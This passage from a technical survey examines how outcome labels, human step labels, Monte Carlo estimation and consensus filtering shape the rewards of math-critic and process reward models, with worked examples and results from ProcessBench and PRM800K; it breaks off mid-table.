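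Under outcome labels, the bonus and penalty would apply only to solutions with wrong answers. They would encourage a critic that can't determine whether an answer is right to report the flaws it finds. But a critic that can determine that the answer is right would earn the most reward by accepting the solution, whatever its flaws. The results also complicate any test of outcome labels, because a critic that becomes more lenient in training may be responding to the large share of right answers rather than to mislabelled flaws.

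The setting is also quite different from step-by-step mathematics. A sentence in a search answer can be true or false largely on its own, whereas a step in a solution usually depends on the steps before it. The critic judges every sentence instead of looking for the first error, and there is no final answer that could be right despite a flaw. Many errors come from unreliable or misread documents, so factual knowledge matters more than checking deductions. Ma and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning did badly partly because their task, unlike mathematics, offers few alternative lines of reasoning to explore. The threshold formula applies to both settings, but the plain reward might do less harm in mathematics.

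### The same solutions with both kinds of label

Lee and colleagues also come close to comparing outcome and step labels directly. They trained models on PRM800K from the same base models, some with outcome labels and some with step labels, and tested them on the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. They call these "aha" solutions, because a solver can make a mistake and later recover from it.

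The models trained on outcome labels scored higher, but the test counted it as correct to accept a flawed solution whose final answer was right. A critic that has to find the first wrong step should reject all of these solutions. By that standard the ranking reverses, because the models trained on outcome labels accepted more of them. When the base model grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the models trained on outcome labels accepted still more, while those trained on step labels accepted fewer. The reward derivation predicts the increase for outcome labels, provided that the larger model is better at telling when an answer is right.

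Some of the difference comes from how the models reach a verdict. A model trained on step labels rejects a solution if any one step looks wrong, whereas a model trained on outcome labels judges the solution as a whole. The outcome-trained model still used the steps to some extent, since its score fell sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. But steps from a different solution are much easier to notice than a single sign error, so the test doesn't show that the model checks each step carefully.

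All of these models learned by imitating labels or written critiques. Lee and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because it is uncommon for such models and would introduce other differences. To test the effect of verdict-agreement rewards, a researcher would need to train copies of one critic on the same solutions, rewarding some for verdicts that match the outcome labels and others for verdicts that match human step labels. Both rewards should depend only on whether the critic flags or accepts the solution. Otherwise, the step labels would also teach the critic where errors are, which could explain any improvement.

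If the answer key has few errors, the two sets of labels would then differ almost entirely on solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. A third copy could train on step labels with the same number flipped at random, to separate the effect of which labels are wrong from the effect of how many are wrong. Repeating the experiment with 50% and 90% right answers would also test the break-even formula.

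The researcher would then need to compare how often each critic finds the first error in right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, and check whether the result depends on the critic's ability to solve the problem. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% with 80% power takes about 385 flawed right-answer solutions per critic, even if the critics judge different solutions. ProcessBench has enough, with 521, but the physics dataset has only 24. Each version would need several training runs because chance can decide the outcome. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed. Running the answer-swap test before and after training would show whether outcome labels had made the critic rely more on the answer.

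## Correcting the labels with step annotations

With step labels, training can reward a critic for reporting errors in solutions that reach the right answer, but human-written labels are expensive. The most common automatic substitute derives step labels from final answers, which brings back much of the original problem of penalising critics for finding real errors.

### What a step label pays for

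With a step label, a critique of the x = −5 solution earns 1 only if it names step 2, whatever the final answer. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques, of which two name step 2, one objects to step 1 and five accept the solution. GRPO then gives each critique one of these advantages:

| Critique | Number | Advantage with the outcome label | Advantage with the step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names step 2 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
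| Objects to step 1 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |
| Accepts the solution | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |

A reward for naming the exact step is harder to earn than one for saying that something is wrong. A critic that is 60% sure of an error, but finds two steps equally likely to contain it, earns 0.3 on average for naming either step and 0.4 for accepting the solution. Step labels can therefore discourage a critic from reporting some justified suspicions.

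Even with step annotations, a critic has a legitimate reason to be more lenient when the answer is right. If it is told that the answer is wrong, there must be an error, so it does best to name the most likely step. If it is told that the answer is right, and 18.8% of right-answer solutions are flawed, it should name a suspicious step only if its evidence is at least 4.3 times as likely in a flawed solution as in a sound one. Even a critic trained on perfect step labels might therefore find fewer errors in right-answer solutions.

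Many steps could be treated differently if each had its own label. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 350 of the 1,928 steps in right-answer solutions (18.2%) were wrong. A single reward for the whole solution treats those wrong steps the same as the correct ones.

### PRM800K

Much of the research on step labels uses PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built from about 12,000 MATH problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Human labelers marked a step as positive if it was correct and reasonable and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the right final answer but no worked solution. In the main phase, they stopped labeling each solution at its first negative step.

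Before joining that phase, each labeler had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the work and removed labelers whose quality dropped too far. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions and kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training.

Lightman and colleagues describe step annotation as too expensive to repeat at full scale with different settings. By comparison, the outcome-label training that Chen and colleagues describe uses 1,024 solutions per training step, so it would go through 75,000 solutions in 74 steps.

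The cost also affected which solutions people read. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highly, because they knew the PRM had missed at least one error in each. In smaller experiments, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer. If 18.8% of those are flawed, as in ProcessBench's MATH set, PRM800K contains about 2,000 flawed right-answer solutions, or 2.7% of the total.

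Outcome labels would therefore wrongly approve very few solutions in PRM800K, and its step labels mostly add the location of errors. Even so, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K found errors about as often in right-answer solutions as in wrong-answer ones. A PRM scores each step from the problem and the steps so far, so it usually doesn't have the final answer when it scores an early step. It has to learn to recognise bad steps, and it can apply this whether the final answer is right or wrong.

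Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that changed only the labels. They trained reward models on the same solutions, using one of three kinds of label for each model: their large PRM's judgement of each step, its judgement of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. They then had each model pick the best of up to 500 solutions to a problem. The step labels worked best, and the large PRM's judgements of whole solutions worked noticeably better than answer checks. They attribute the advantage over answer checks to the large PRM's more accurate labels for flawed solutions with right answers.

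This is direct evidence that correcting the overall label helps, even on a test that counts only final answers. However, the evidence comes from reward models that output scores, not critics trained with reinforcement learning.

### Monte Carlo estimation

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) presents a way to build step labels without human annotators. Its labels come from Monte Carlo estimation, which labels a step as follows:

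1. Cut the solution off after the step.
2. Have a language model write several independent continuations from that point to a final answer.
3. Count how many of the answers match the reference answer.
4. Turn the count into a label.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas for the last step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 ("sound") if at least one continuation reaches that answer, and 0 ("wrong") if none does.

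In another version of the 3x − 7 = 8 example, the problem asks for x itself, and a solver writes "x = −5" at step 2. The model writes eight continuations from there. Five keep the mistake and answer −5, while three recheck the division and answer 5. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is "sound", even though the step is false. If no continuation had caught the mistake, the soft label would have been 0 and the hard label "wrong".

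The procedure uses computing time instead of human annotators. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. The resulting labels are useful for training solvers. In *Math-Shepherd*, reinforcement learning with step scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

### How the original fault returns

The original question, however, asks for |x|, so all eight continuations from "x = −5" can repeat the mistake and still answer 5. The soft label is then 1 and the hard label is "sound", so a critic that correctly flags step 2 is again penalised. More continuations would not help, because the error does not change the answer.

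Other errors receive the wrong label because the model sometimes repairs them. If each continuation from a wrong step has an independent 5% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of eight will reach it 34% of the time, and the step's hard label will be "sound". At a 10% chance, this happens 57% of the time. A model that is better at noticing mistakes therefore produces worse labels for wrong steps.

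The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems. If the model reaches the right answer only 10% of the time from a sound step, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets the label "wrong". With more continuations this happens less often, but more wrong steps get the label "sound". With 32 continuations, a wrong step from which the model still reaches the right answer 5% of the time gets the label "sound" in 81% of cases.

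These mistakes are more common in right-answer solutions. Such a solution has already gone from the wrong step to the right answer once, so its error is more likely to be harmless or easy to repair. Suppose 10% of errors never affect the answer, and solvers who make the other 90% still reach the right answer only 5% of the time. Then 69% of the flawed solutions that reach the right answer contain a harmless error. With eight continuations, hard labels would mark the flawed step as wrong in 66% of the flawed wrong-answer solutions but in only 21% of the flawed right-answer ones. A PRM trained on these labels would tend to show a similar gap, as the Math-Shepherd version of Qwen2.5-Math does.

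A stricter rule could require more than one continuation to reach the right answer before calling a step sound. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million examples, and the PRMs got worse at both finding errors and picking right answers as the threshold rose. They recommend calling a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail. A higher threshold catches more errors that the model sometimes repairs, but it also rejects more sound steps on hard problems. No threshold can catch an error if every continuation after it still reaches the right answer.

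### Three sources of labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained three PRMs from the same base model, each on a different source of step labels, and tested them on ProcessBench. Two learned from the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger language model that judged every step directly. The third learned from PRM800K. In the table, F1 combines the "errors found" and "sound accepted" rates.

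| Label source | Samples | Average F1 | MATH: errors found | MATH: sound accepted | OlympiadBench: errors found | OlympiadBench: sound accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1% | 35.2% | 71.9% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5% | 33.5% | 94.8% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5% | 48.0% | 90.1% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The comparison between Monte Carlo and model labels is fairly well controlled, because the problems, solutions and base model are the same. But leniency is not the main reason for the low Monte Carlo score. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected more than half of the sound solutions, as would be expected if its labels marked sound steps on hard problems as wrong. On MATH, it found slightly more errors than the PRM trained on model labels and scored lower only because it raised more false alarms. On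 GSM8K, where continuations from a sound step usually succeed, it had the higher F1, 74.0% against 60.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the PRMs on only the flawed solutions with right answers. They report that human labels were best for finding these errors, followed by model labels and then Monte Carlo labels. This reversed the ranking in best-of-eight selection, where Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, model labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%.

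The lead of the human labels is harder to interpret, because PRM800K differs in other ways too. All its problems come from MATH, its solutions come from a different solver, and most of those solutions were chosen because they were convincing but had wrong answers. Such hard examples may have taught the PRM more than ordinary ones would. But training only on MATH problems should have hurt the PRM on the Olympiad-level sets, and the PRM trained on human labels did better there too.

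The sample sizes may not be comparable either. PRM800K has about 102,000 solutions even before filtering, so the 264,000 samples can't all be whole solutions and probably include partial ones. Human labels may still be more efficient, but the table doesn't show by how much.

Labels from a language model are also flawed, because a model that misses subtle errors labels those steps correct whether the final answer is right or wrong. As a critic, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct locates 38.7% of the errors in OlympiadBench and accepts 92.6% of the correct solutions. The PRM trained on its labels was even more lenient.

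### DeepCritic

Those PRMs learned by imitating labels, whereas Yang and colleagues used step labels as a reinforcement learning reward for DeepCritic, which they built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one version on human labels and another on labels from a Monte Carlo procedure with extra safeguards.

The critic was first trained to imitate written critiques. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued each step in a sample of PRM800K solutions, then wrote a second critique that either checked the step by another method or looked for faults in the first critique. The researchers kept a solution only if the second critiques agreed with the human labels on all its steps, and had the same model merge each pair of critiques into one. In the solutions they kept, the second critiques corrected the verdict on 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps. Training on the resulting 4,500 critiques raised the average F1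 from 34.1% to 54.1% across six test sets: the four in ProcessBench, one from PRM800K, and MR-GSM8K, a set of grade-school solutions.

In the second stage, the critic wrote eight critiques of each solution, and GRPO updated the critic using a reward for verdicts that agreed with the step labels. One version was trained on 40,700 examples from PRM800K and the other on 14,200 automatically labelled examples.

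For the automatic set, three small Qwen models solved problems from GSM8K, MATH and Olympiad collections. The researchers discarded problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continue the solutions from each step and applied these rules:

- A wrong-answer solution has its first error at step k if every continuation from step k and from all later steps fails, while more than half succeed from each earlier step.
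- A right-answer solution has no error if more than half of the continuations succeed from every intermediate step.
- The researchers discard any solution that fits neither rule.

This procedure therefore never labels a solution with the right answer as having an error, but either labels it sound or removes it from the training set. The table compares the resulting rewards with those from accurate human labels.

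| Right-answer solution | Human step labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error that most continuations survive | 1 for naming the step | 1 for accepting the solution |
| Contains an error that most continuations don't survive | 1 for naming the step | Discarded |
| Sound, and most continuations succeed from every step | 1 for accepting the solution | 1 for accepting the solution |
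| Sound, but continuations often fail | 1 for accepting the solution | Discarded |

Discarding suspect solutions removes some of the wrong penalties. With eight continuations per step, if the model still reaches the right answer a quarter of the time after an error, the error would pass the test at that step only 3% of the time. If the model reaches the right answer half the time, the error would pass 36% of the time, and at 90% it would almost always pass. The x = −5 solution would pass every time, and the critic would earn 0 for naming step 2. When the rule works, it prevents a penalty, but the critic still earns no reward for finding an error in a solution with the right answer.

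Harmless errors can also cause wrong labels on solutions with wrong answers. Suppose step 2 wrongly gives x = −5, and step 3 states that the absolute value of −5 is −5. Continuations from step 2 succeed, but continuations from step 3 fail if none of them catches the new mistake. The label then places the first error at step 3, and a critic that correctly names step 2 earns 0.

The rule also selects for problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can usually solve, because more than half of its continuations from each step before the error must succeed. The critic starts from the same model, so it can probably work out many of the answers itself. On these problems, the critic has the strongest incentive to judge a right-answer solution by its answer.

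Both versions nevertheless improved considerably:

| Training | Average F1 (six test sets) | MATH: errors found | MATH: sound accepted | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: sound accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed critiques only | 54.1% | 47.0% | 87.7% | 30.2% | 75.1% |
| Plus 14,200 automatic examples | 63.5% | 57.4% | 77.3% | 45.8% | 64.3% |
| Plus 40,700 human-labelled examples | 67.1% | 64.3% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 71.0% |

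The version trained on automatic labels became stricter overall. It found more errors, but its acceptance rate for sound solutions in MATH and Omni-MATH fell by about 10 percentage points. It may still be lenient towards flawed solutions with right answers. The published figures for errors found might not show this, because they combine those solutions with wrong-answer ones.

The version trained on human labels scores 3.6 points higher, but better labels are only one possible reason. It had almost three times as many examples and, at the same batch size and number of passes, about 640 training updates compared with 220. Its solutions came from the same dataset as the seed critiques. Its problems all came from MATH, and its lead is largest on the MATH set in ProcessBench, at 7.0 F1 points compared with 3.3 to 3.7 on the other three sets. On MR-GSM8K, the two versions are nearly equal at 77.3%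 and 77.2%. The automatic version also doesn't show what a critic can learn without human labels, because its seed critiques were filtered using human labels.

A critic that objects to right-answer solutions could lead solvers to replace right answers with wrong ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by having solvers revise the solutions that the version trained on human labels rejected. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 1.4% from right to wrong, which raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2%. For a solver with 72 billion parameters, the figures were 7.0% and 2.0%.

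### Soundness and the chance of success

Monte Carlo estimation measures whether a solver can still reach the right answer, which is a different property from whether a step is sound. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts the chance of success a value model, to distinguish it from a PRM that judges the current step. The two properties can come apart in either direction:

| Step | Sound? | Chance of reaching the right answer |
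|---|---|---|
| "3x = 15" | Yes | High |
| "x = −5", when the problem asks for the absolute value of x | No | High |
| A restatement of a hard problem, with no plan for solving it | Yes | Low |
| "x = −5", when the problem asks for x | No | Low, unless the solver notices |

Papers from 2026 still define the target differently. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, so "x = −5" is wrong in both versions of the problem. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the solution so far, so "x = −5" can score near 1 when the problem asks for the absolute value. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the name PRM for both kinds of model. A developer who trains a critic on labels from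 a PRM therefore needs to know which property the PRM predicts.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two predictors. One is an existing PRM that estimates whether the next step is correct. The other, trained on ten continuations from each partial solution in PRM800K, predicts the share of continuations that reach the right answer. As a solver writes, the method accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on the product of the two estimates. The paper gives the example of a solver that keeps restating a problem or listing its constraints, so that each step is correct but the solution makes no progress. Both estimates are useful for guiding a solver, but a critic that has to name the first wrong step should get its reward from the correctness estimate alone, because the other can stay high after an error that doesn't prevent a right answer.

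Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train one PRM on both step and outcome labels without assuming that a right answer makes every step sound. At each step, the PRM predicts a break probability α, that valid reasoning becomes invalid, and a repair probability β, that the step fixes an earlier error. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

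v(1 − α) + (1 − v)β.

Suppose a solver writes "x = −5" at step 2 and corrects it to 5 at step 3. If the PRM assigns step 2 a break probability of 0.9, the probability of valid reasoning falls from 1 to 0.1. If it then assigns step 3 a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0, the probability of valid reasoning rises to 0.91. The PRM's final prediction can therefore match the outcome label "correct" while step 2 is marked as an error.

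The outcome label still puts some pressure on the PRM to excuse step 2, but much less once the PRM has learned to recognise repairs. By Gan and colleagues' gradient formula, this pressure is about 43 times as strong when the repair probability at step 3 is 0.1 as when it is 0.9. In the original x = −5 solution, however, the error is never corrected, so the label "correct" is still wrong. Gan and colleagues reduce such cases by using outcome-labelled solutions that a language model has already filtered.

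On ProcessBench, their PRM scored 58.3% when trained on a fifth of PRM800K alone, 56.2% on outcome labels alone and 65.8% on both. Holding the repair probability at zero lowered the combined score to 64.5%. Part of the gain from combining labels may come from the additional solutions. These scores also don't separate flawed solutions with right answers from the rest.

Formal proof checking can label steps without relying on the final answer or on human readers. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels by translating each step into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Such a checker would reject the claim that 15 divided by 3 is −5, whatever the problem asked for. But a failed translation can make a sound step look wrong. In one example, a step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it was labelled "theorem misapplication" because the Lean version named the theorem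 in a form that the software library did not accept.

*LeanPRM* also marks the first unjustified step, even if the step is true, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. At three points in training, the model's first flag came before ProcessBench's first error in 158, 236 and then 379 solutions. The researchers think this difference in labelling rules causes most of the model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they have not yet checked the early flags to confirm this.

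## Correcting the labels by consensus filtering and denoising

Monte Carlo estimation and a language model that judges each step directly both mislabel some steps, but for different reasons, so a developer can use each to check the other. Zhang and colleagues do this with consensus filtering, which keeps a training example only if both methods agree on which step contains its first error.

### How the filter works

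Zhang and colleagues started from about 500,000 problems with reference answers. Their procedure for each problem was:

1. Qwen models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters write six to eight solutions.
2. Monte Carlo estimation, with eight continuations per step, places the first error at the first step from which all eight fail.
3. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acts as a judge and checks the same solution step by step.
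4. The filter keeps the solution if both methods name the same first wrong step, or if neither finds an error. It discards all other solutions.

They first applied the filter to the 860,000 solutions from their comparison of label sources, and it kept about 40% of them. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on this smaller set clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. In best-of-eight selection, the three PRMs hardly differed. Compared with using the judge's labels alone, the filter therefore reduced the amount of training data but did not make the PRM noticeably more accurate. It also saved no labelling work, because the Monte Carlo method and the judge both had to label every solution first.

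In a larger run, where the filter cut 3 million examples to 1.5 million, Zhang and colleagues compared hard labels with soft ones. The choice made little difference before filtering, but hard labels were much better afterwards. If five of eight continuations from a sound step succeed, its soft label is 0.625. The filter does not correct this because it only compares where the first error lies. Zhang and colleagues think that such labels make it harder for a PRM to tell sound steps from wrong ones.

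They released two PRMs trained on filtered data, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their average F1 scores on ProcessBench are 73.5% and 78.3%. When selecting from eight solutions, the smaller PRM picked a right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for taking the most common answer.

Filtering alone can't explain these scores. The PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5%, and the PRM trained on the first filtered set matched it. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored about 27 points higher than both, but it was trained on more than four times as many filtered examples as that first set, drawn from a wider mix of solvers.

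### Accuracy on flawed solutions with right answers

Of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the released ones are far better at finding errors in right-answer solutions. The smaller one located 290 of the 521 errors in ProcessBench's flawed right-answer solutions, and the larger one located 342. The PRM trained on PRM800K, which has the same base model as the smaller one, located 174.

The table compares their accuracy on flawed solutions with right and wrong answers. The wrong-answer figures come from the same subtraction as before.

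| Problem set | 7B, right answer | 7B, wrong answer | 72B, right answer | 72B, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.4% | 58.0% | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 56.0% | 54.8% | 64.5% | 65.0% |

The gap in error detection between right-answer and wrong-answer solutions has almost disappeared, except on OlympiadBench. Over the three sets, the smaller released PRM found 287 errors in right-answer solutions. It would have found about 299 if it had detected them at the same rates as errors in wrong-answer solutions. The shortfall was much larger for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's unfiltered labels. But the smaller released PRM still misses 44% of the errors in right-answer solutions, and the larger one misses 34%.

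### What happens to the x = −5 solution

Monte Carlo estimation finds no error in the x = −5 solution, because the false value does not change the answer. If the judge marks step 2 as wrong, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the solution. A critic trained on the filtered data then gets neither a penalty nor a reward for finding this error.

If the judge misses the error, both methods find nothing wrong. The filter then keeps the solution as an example of sound reasoning, and a critic that flags step 2 is penalised as before. The critic is rewarded for a correct flag only if the judge identifies the right step and all eight continuations from that step fail, even though the original solver reached the right answer from there.

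A rough calculation shows how often each case might occur. Suppose 188 of 1,000 right-answer solutions to MATH problems are flawed, as in ProcessBench. Suppose also that Monte Carlo labels identify the error in 21% of the flawed solutions, the figure from the earlier example of harmless and repairable errors, and accept every sound one. On ProcessBench's MATH set, the judge locates 46.3% of errors and accepts 93.1% of sound solutions. Assume that its misses are independent of the continuations and that it accepts every solution whose error it misses.

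| Result of the filter | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, labelled "no error" | 756 | 80 |
| Kept, labelled with the true error | 0 | 18 |
| Discarded | 56 | 90 |

After filtering, about 10% of the solutions labelled "no error" are flawed, compared with 18.8% under outcome labels. The rate falls mainly because the filter discards flawed solutions, and only 18 of the 188 flawed solutions would reward a critic for finding the error. With the judge's accuracy on Omni-MATH and that set's flaw rate of 51.8%, about 37% of the "no error" labels would be wrong. These figures are somewhat too high, because the judge sometimes objects to the wrong step instead of accepting the solution, and the filter usually discards those solutions too.

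### Why the PRMs could improve anyway

Zhang and colleagues did not test why their PRMs do so well on flawed right-answer solutions, so any explanation is an interpretation. One possibility is that the filter removes contradictory examples. Under outcome labels, a division error counts as a mistake in one solution and as acceptable in another, depending on the final answer. If the judge finds an error in a solution, the filter keeps that solution only if the label marks the same error. A PRM can therefore learn what a division error looks like from wrong-answer solutions, and few right-answer solutions remain in which the same error is labelled acceptable.

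The smaller PRM also finds more errors than the judge that helped label its data (68.0% against 46.3% on MATH). This could happen if the judge catches a kind of error in some solutions but misses it in others, because the PRM can learn from the errors the judge catches. If the judge always misses a kind of error, the filtered labels can't teach the PRM to find it in this way.

These results may not carry over to critics trained with reinforcement learning. In the example above, the filter keeps 854 right-answer solutions and labels 836 of them "no error". A critic that accepts every right answer would match 98% of these labels, so filtering does little to discourage answer checking. This shortcut is easier for a critic to learn than for a PRM, because a critic typically reads the whole solution, including the answer, before it gives a verdict.

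### Whether filtering changes the mix of solutions

A filter can also leave a training set that no longer resembles the solutions a model will check. Lee and colleagues found this with their filter, which keeps a model-written critique only if its verdicts match the existing labels. Papers also call this consensus filtering, although it compares a critique with a label rather than two labelling methods with each other.

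The problem appeared on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and medicine. Requiring the verdicts to match the labels at every step up to the first error removed many critiques of long solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, which is small when two sets of solutions have similar lengths. The distance between the training and test solutions was 0.20 before filtering, 0.53 when only the verdict on the final answer had to match, and 3.08 when the step verdicts had to match.

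Models trained on the step-filtered critiques did worst in the fields where lengths had shifted most. The correlation between the distance and the improvement over majority voting was −0.625, across only 14 fields. Lee and colleagues also tried a looser filter and had Gemini 2.0 Flash refine the step labels. More critiques survived, but neither change substantially reduced the distance or improved the results. It is therefore still unclear whether restoring the original lengths would have helped.

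Their results weaken the objection for mathematics. With human step labels from PRM800K, filtering by step verdicts made the training solutions more similar in length to the test ones, reducing the distance from 2.76 to 1.60.

Zhang and colleagues' filter could still favour short solutions, because each extra step gives the two methods another chance to disagree. If they agreed on each step independently 95% of the time, a 5-step solution would pass 77% of the time and a 20-step one 36% of the time. The filter could also favour easy problems, where continuations from sound steps usually succeed and the judge is more accurate. Because flawed solutions with right answers are most common on hard problems, the filter may remove many of the examples most useful for training a critic.

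### Whether agreement is good evidence

Two labellers that make the same mistakes can agree on a wrong label. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often language models do this when judging which of two responses is better. Their main group of ten judges consisted of five open-weight models with two prompts each. They calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the judges fail on the same examples.

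The average correlation was 0.206. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so the ten judges provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. This number describes how much the judges' average error rate varies, and it does not predict the accuracy of their majority vote.

More accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. The errors of frontier judges were much less correlated with those of open-weight judges, at 0.07 on average.

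These results do not directly measure Zhang and colleagues' filter. One of its labellers is a judge, but the other checks whether continuations reach the reference answer, so there is less reason to expect the same blind spots. Hossain and colleagues also caution that their estimates may not apply to very different tasks.

On right-answer solutions, however, the two methods can agree on a wrong label even if they have different weaknesses. Monte Carlo estimation accepts nearly every error that leaves the answer intact, so when it agrees with the judge that a solution is sound, it adds little evidence. In the example above, it accepts 79% of flawed right-answer solutions and all sound ones, so its acceptance raises the odds that a solution is sound by a factor of only 1.27, compared with about 1.7 for the judge's. Agreement that a particular step is wrong is much stronger evidence, since two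 such different methods would seldom pick the same step by accident.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a consensus against a small set of trusted labels, and their own methods need about 100 of them. A developer could have experts read 100 right-answer solutions that the filter kept as "no error". The share in which the experts found errors would estimate how often the filtered labels still penalise accurate criticism, though it would miss any errors the experts overlooked.

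### Repairing labels instead of discarding solutions

Some developers keep the solution and try to correct its Monte Carlo labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes having a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects an earlier step. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the version of the example that asks for x itself, only continuations that recheck the division succeed. The new rule counts them as failures, so the hard label for "x = −5" changes from "sound" to "wrong" and the critic is rewarded for correctly flagging the step.

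The rule does not help when the problem asks for |x|, because a continuation that keeps the false value contains no correction. In the earlier example, 31% of flawed right-answer solutions contained an error that the solver had corrected. If the language model detected every correction, the share with the right error label could rise from 21% to 31%, and the remaining 69% would still be labelled sound.

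The method then trains a PRM on these labels and replaces a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. It repeats this several times. This second stage could correct the |x| case if the PRM had learned from other solutions that such a division is wrong, but it could also spread the PRM's own mistakes.

The experiments used 128,000 solutions with about a million steps. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4% with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3% after the first stage and 57.4% after the second. The PRM trained on consensus-filtered data still scores much higher, at 73.5%, although it used about 12 times as many solutions and a much larger judge.

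Partly to avoid needing a large outside judge, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, clean up Monte Carlo labels without one. They first measure how often the model that writes the continuations can solve each problem from the start, which they call its self-confidence. They then divide a step's share of successful continuations by this number, capping the result at 1. If three of eight continuations from a step succeed and the model solves the problem half the time, the adjusted label is 0.375/0.5, or 0.75. This makes allowance for sound steps on problems the model finds hard.

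Their method raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9% to 59.1%, but it does not prevent a critic from being penalised for accurate criticism of right-answer solutions. To save computing time, Ding and colleagues check the steps only of wrong-answer solutions. They label every step of a right-answer solution as correct if the model usually solves the problem. They argue that few such solutions are flawed, and their comparison with ProcessBench's expert labels supports this, since wrong "no error" labels were much rarer on problems the model usually solved. However, the x = −5 solution answers an easy problem, so it would enter the training set with every step labelled correct.

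### Scoring a critique by the revisions it produces

A developer can also leave the label unchanged and test whether a critique helps someone fix the solution. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the DeepCritic work, uses this idea to reduce errors in a critic's reward. One model writes solutions to about 16,000 competition-style problems, critiques some of those solutions, and learns from both tasks. When its attempts at a problem include both right and wrong answers, the researchers keep one solution of each kind for it to critique.

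The basic reward is 0.7 if the critique's verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise. To this they add a reward for revision. The model revises the solution after reading the critique, and s is the share of revisions that reach the right answer. A critique that called the solution wrong earns an extra 0.7s, and one that called it correct earns an extra 0.1s. The totals are:

| Solution | Reward for flagging an error | Reward for accepting |
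|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.7 + 0.7s | 0.1s |
| Right answer, sound or flawed | 0.7s | 0.7 + 0.1s |

For the x = −5 solution, a critique that names step 2 should lead to a revision that corrects the sign and still answers 5. The critique then earns 0.7 instead of 0. This improves on RefCritic, whose revision reward applies only to wrong-answer solutions. But a critique that accepts the solution also leads to the answer 5, and it earns 0.8. Accepting a right-answer solution always earns at least 0.7, which is the most that flagging it can earn.

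The effect on training depends on the other critiques in the group. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques, of which two name step 2, one objects to the sound first step and causes a wrong revision, and five accept the solution. If these eight form their own GRPO group, the advantages are:

| Critique | Number | Reward with revisions | Advantage without revisions | Advantage with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
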